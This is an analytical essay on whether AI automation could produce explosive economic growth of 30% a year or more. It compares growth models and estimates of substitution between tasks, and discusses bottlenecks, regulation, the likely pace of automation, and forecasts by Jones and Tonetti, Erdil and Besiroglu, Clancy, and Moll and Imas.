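If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed newer figures in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and said that growth "could indeed explode", but slowly. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth must pass 30% on the way, so the scenario meets Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for the United States decades before the end of the century.

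The slow scenario is also less secure than its smooth path suggests. Growth in the model eventually explodes if a measure of the whole feedback loop, similar to r + d in Erdil and Besiroglu's version, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 from the historical data and 2.06 from the computer industry. Under their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the historical figure to about 1.3. Growth would still take a long time to build up, but it would no longer level off.

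### How much stays unautomated, and for how long

Jones's best-known example is software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones calculates that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be below 1%, and automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives rises of 8-fold or 3,200-fold in other cases, but it nearly matches Jones's result when applied to his software example. With σ at one half and 98% of tasks unautomated, output rises by 4%, two percentage points more than Jones finds. The difference comes from moving the people and equipment that used to make software into other work, which Jones's example leaves out. This adds more when there are more people and equipment to move. In the cognitive work example, it would raise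 the gain from under 20% to nearly 80%.

The formula for the level effect can also be written as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), and Jones and Tonetti have the same term in their equation for labour productivity. So the two sides largely agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about how far and how quickly f will fall.

Under the shared formula, if machines have unlimited capacity on every task they automate and σ is 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, raises output by about 2.4% a year. For 30% growth from this source alone, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. After a decade, people would be doing only about a sixth of the tasks they do today. If σ were 0.7, about 8% a year would be enough, so the disagreement over σ changes the required speed of automation by roughly a factor of two.

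Without added obstacles, bottlenecks seem to matter little in Epoch AI's GATE model, which combines AI development with the wider economy. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, although exceeding 30% growth requires AI to do 50–70%. They then add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and workers cannot move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

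GATE uses a σ of about 0.6. At that value, automating 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold in the level-effect formula, which averages 20% a year if it happens over five years. The high growth comes from automation happening within a few years. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's timing, and they call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and they can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. GATE is decent evidence that fast automation would overcome moderate bottlenecks, but it gives little reason to expect automation to be that fast.

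Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, have a better answer to the software example. Jones imagines unlimited software in an economy whose other technology stays the same. In Davidson and Halperin's model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes output reach infinity within six years, so in this model software's small share of GDP is a poor guide to its importance. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough, so their result also depends on speed.

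Other critics think that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a strong objection, because fixing bottlenecks earns high returns, as Jones also stresses. In Jones and Tonetti's own data, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, while labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. The average remaining task therefore accounts for a larger share of income than before, and the reward for automating it has grown. Coey quotes the finding that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 from a January 2026 version that Jones and Tonetti have since replaced, but the objection applies equally to the later version.

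Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow directly through investment. This wouldn't require a new kind of model, because the machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already do anything a digital worker could. Adding them would mean assuming that machines suddenly improve at many tasks at once, which data from 1950 to 2023 can't rule out. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

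Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several more decades people will still care for dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings, teach kindergarten, negotiate delicate deals and play professional sport. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disputes this forecast. It predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because robots now need mostly ordinary engineering and more training data. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. People will rewire buildings only until robots can do it, but professional sport may stay human because spectators want it to. If the post is right about robots, the weak links that remain after 2030 will mostly be inputs such as energy.

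## How fast automation would come, and how likely explosive growth is

If automation were slow enough, growth might never reach 30% a year, even with machines that could eventually do nearly all work. Governments could deliberately slow it, and some tasks could take much longer to automate than others. Erdil and Besiroglu rate both "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict the largest runs for training AI models, or make them more expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on runs beyond about 10^27 FLOP for some time, because runs that large need so much hardware. Governments could also require a human to supervise AI in certain work, for example in courtrooms or hospitals. They could apply intellectual property law strictly enough to keep developers from using much of their training data, which would give companies less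 reason to invest in AI.

Recent measures along these lines have been mild. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't limit model size. Illinois banned AI therapy the same month, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that the AI company Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. None of these would do much to slow automation across the economy. The American government has gone further at least once, by a route that Erdil and Besiroglu don't list. Binder (2026) mentions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government temporarily placed export controls on the model because it was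 so good at hacking.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that held AI back would give up military strength and the chance to multiply its output, so it would have strong reasons to break any agreement.

Their historical example is Britain, which banned the export of Industrial Revolution machines and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology leaks, but weaker evidence about whether a country would restrain its own use of it, since Britain willingly used the machines itself. In *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive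 growth. Besiroglu accepted that regulation had arguably slowed nuclear energy, human genetic manipulation and gene drives, but argued that the economic gains from AI would be much larger.

Leaks in the restrictions matter because one permissive country could be enough to cause explosive growth. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 50% a year while all the others grew by 2%, world growth would pass 30% in the eighth year. To prevent explosive growth this century, restrictions would have to cover nearly the whole world economy and last for decades.

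Falling costs would also make limits on training harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, while the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of 3,000 to 165,000 in ten years. A training run that once cost $100 million would then cost at most about $35,000, so inspectors would have to watch far more than a few large companies.

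This works against limits on training, but much less against bans on using AI for certain work. A hospital can't easily hide that AI is treating its patients, and an economy with billions of AI workers needs data centres and power stations that anyone can see. Such bans would probably end because voters or governments wanted the extra output, not because the bans had become impossible to enforce.

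### Slow automation

Tasks may differ enormously in how much computing power and data AI needs to learn them. If so, many decades could pass between automating the first economically important tasks and the last. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would average only 12% a year if it took 80 years. Physical work is the most likely cause of such a delay, since general-purpose robots may need a great deal of computing, data and research. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection to explosive growth more compelling than most others.

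They doubt it mainly because the gap in computing doesn't seem large enough. The largest plausible estimate they know of is ten orders of magnitude, meaning full automation would need ten billion times as much training computation as AI that has only begun to affect growth. If the trends in algorithms and prices above continued, developers would cross this gap in 19 to 29 years without increasing their spending, and sooner if their budgets grew. Erdil and Besiroglu treat 30–40 years as the slowest likely case. Their estimate leaves out the time companies would need to build robots or to collect data on jobs that nobody has recorded. Over 40 years, even a 10,000-fold rise in output averages 26% a year, so growth would pass 30% in some years only if it were uneven.

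Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth from automation to be uneven, with most of it coming at the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. They therefore find it hard to construct a scenario in which full automation happens without explosive growth.

It is less difficult if σ is close to 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic for consumers' preferences. In the table, machines take over the same number of tasks every year until none is left, doing each at a hundredth of its old cost. People move freely into the remaining tasks. Automation is the only thing that raises output, which grows 100-fold in total.

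| σ between tasks | Time to full automation | Growth in the first year | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 years | 1.4% | 32% |
| 1/3 | 40 years | 3.7% | 86% |
| 2/3 | 100 years | 2.4% | 11% |
| 2/3 | 40 years | 6.1% | 29.9% |

Tight bottlenecks hold growth down for most of the century and then make it explosive at the end, a possibility Besiroglu also raised in the debate. With looser bottlenecks, growth reaches 30% only if automation finishes within about 40 years.

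The late surge also requires machines to take over every task. If they took over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, such as the 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's data, people would always have some tasks left, and the surge would never happen.

### Measurement and earlier technologies

Official statistics might miss explosive growth, because statisticians are slow to include new products and GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. But early estimates of American GDP have not been consistently too low, and a study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite finds that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. They think it "unlikely" that errors would hide explosive growth, and "exceptionally unlikely" (a chance below 1%) that uncounted benefits would prevent it in any sense they care about.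 That may be right, but growth missing from the statistics wouldn't meet their own definition of explosive growth.

Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without lifting growth above its usual 2% or so per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason to doubt that any given new technology will cause explosive growth, and they don't expect it even from fusion power. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because no earlier technology allowed investment to increase the supply of labour. They rate the objection based on past technologies "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. The exception is reasonable for AI that does nearly all work, but AI that did only some of it might have an effect more like that of computers.

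### Putting the odds together

Erdil and Besiroglu state their overall estimate in two ways that aren't equivalent. In their discussion, they say that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%), and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they put the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth at about even. This second estimate also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive, which they don't try to establish in the paper.

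In the debate, Besiroglu put the chance that such AI arrives this century at about 80%. At that figure, a 50% chance of explosive growth given AGI would mean a 40% chance overall, while a 50% chance overall would require a 63% chance given AGI. All these chances of explosive growth fall within the 33–66% band, so the two statements are compatible, but only because the band is so wide.

The grades for the nine objections provide a rough check. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of them "unlikely" to block explosive growth and the other four "very unlikely". If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks it would be

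0.67^5 × 0.90^4 = 9%

with every objection at the top of its band, and

0.90^5 × 0.99^4 = 57%

with every objection at the bottom. At the middle of the bands, the chance is 24%, barely above the level that Erdil and Besiroglu call unreasonably low.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If two objections each block explosive growth in three of ten equally likely futures, seven futures are left when both apply in the same three, but only four when they apply in different ones. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections overlap mainly because they depend on how much a large number of capable AI systems can achieve. If such systems are less valuable than growth models suggest, companies will invest less in automation, governments will have less reason to lift restrictions, and solving alignment will seem less urgent. Several objections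 also depend on the same low value of σ. With complete overlap, the chance that nothing blocks explosive growth would rise from 24% to about 78%, so even odds imply a good deal of overlap.

Regulation may not fit this pattern. More capable AI gives governments more reason to allow it but also more reason to fear it, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed. The grades also reflect only whether each objection would block explosive growth by itself, but obstacles can add up. If growth would otherwise be 60% a year and three obstacles each cut it by a quarter, it falls to about 25%, although none of them alone would bring it below 30%.

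### Clancy's case for slower growth

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, based much of his case on this kind of accumulation. He and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. This rate is lower than the paper's but has to last much longer. Given AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

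Clancy used a simple model of research to explain why automation hasn't raised growth so far. In the model, 2% growth requires researchers to complete a long list of tasks, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they replace can move to the remaining tasks and supply the extra hours, so growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

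Clancy doubted that fast automation or explosive growth would happen, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, since the necessary data don't exist yet. Crops take time to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Builders need planning permission, and many professionals need licences. Some of the extra intelligence would also cancel itself out, for instance when competing advertisers used it against each other.

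Besiroglu replied that researchers with far more resources could run hundreds of experiments at once, design them better and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy considered this speculative. I agree, but it is also speculative to assume that these delays would persist despite a thousandfold increase in research effort. Besiroglu also responded plausibly to the historical argument, saying that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes to the rest, whereas general AI could take over many tasks at once.

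### Forecasts for the next few years

Explosive growth hasn't begun yet. In a September 2026 article about advanced economies, Moll and Imas put growth at about 2% a year. Besiroglu recalled in an Epoch AI podcast that he once told a development economist that growth of 30% a year was plausible. The economist asked whether he meant 30% per decade, which is roughly the current world rate.

Moll and Imas consider 4–5% growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They agree that AI's abilities are improving explosively, but argue that double-digit growth would also require fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks and a surge in technology from automated research. Their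 requirement that all of these conditions hold is stricter than Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about a multiplying workforce, which doesn't need faster research. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so explosive growth could still come this century even if they are right about the next 15 years.

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios stop even earlier. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the American economy up to 2030, with a σ of 0.5. By then, AI has raised GDP by 1.6% in their modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. Only the extreme scenario reaches growth of 15% a year, half the explosive threshold. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, two of the things most likely to push growth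 higher. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, thinks growth could be much faster than in any of these scenarios. He concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

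### What Erdil and Besiroglu have said since

In a conversation from the first half of 2025 that Epoch AI published, Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years until American or world growth exceeds 5% for a couple of years in a row. His median for AI that can do any remote job was about 30 years, down from 40 in November 2023, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. On his median estimate for growth, 5% would arrive around 2060, leaving about 40 years for growth to reach 30% before the century ends.

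Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett also argued that most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary work across the economy, not from brilliant research. Erdil said that mathematics, for example, is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. Events so far fit this view. Binder notes that AI has begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and growth is still about 2%. But this is a change of emphasis from the 2023 paper. Epoch AI's summary of that paper called the feedback from AI research the strongest argument for explosive growth. The later view relies more on growth in the number of AI workers and robots, and therefore on their cost.

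Erdil and Besiroglu have had a commercial interest in automation since 2025, when they founded Mechanize with Barnett. The company develops simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy", according to its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*. Fortune reports that Mechanize's website cites the roughly $60 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote and revised the paper before founding the company. Their later emphasis on broad automation deserves more caution because it matches what Mechanize sells, although a forecast that AI will need another 30 years to do any remote job does little to promote the company.
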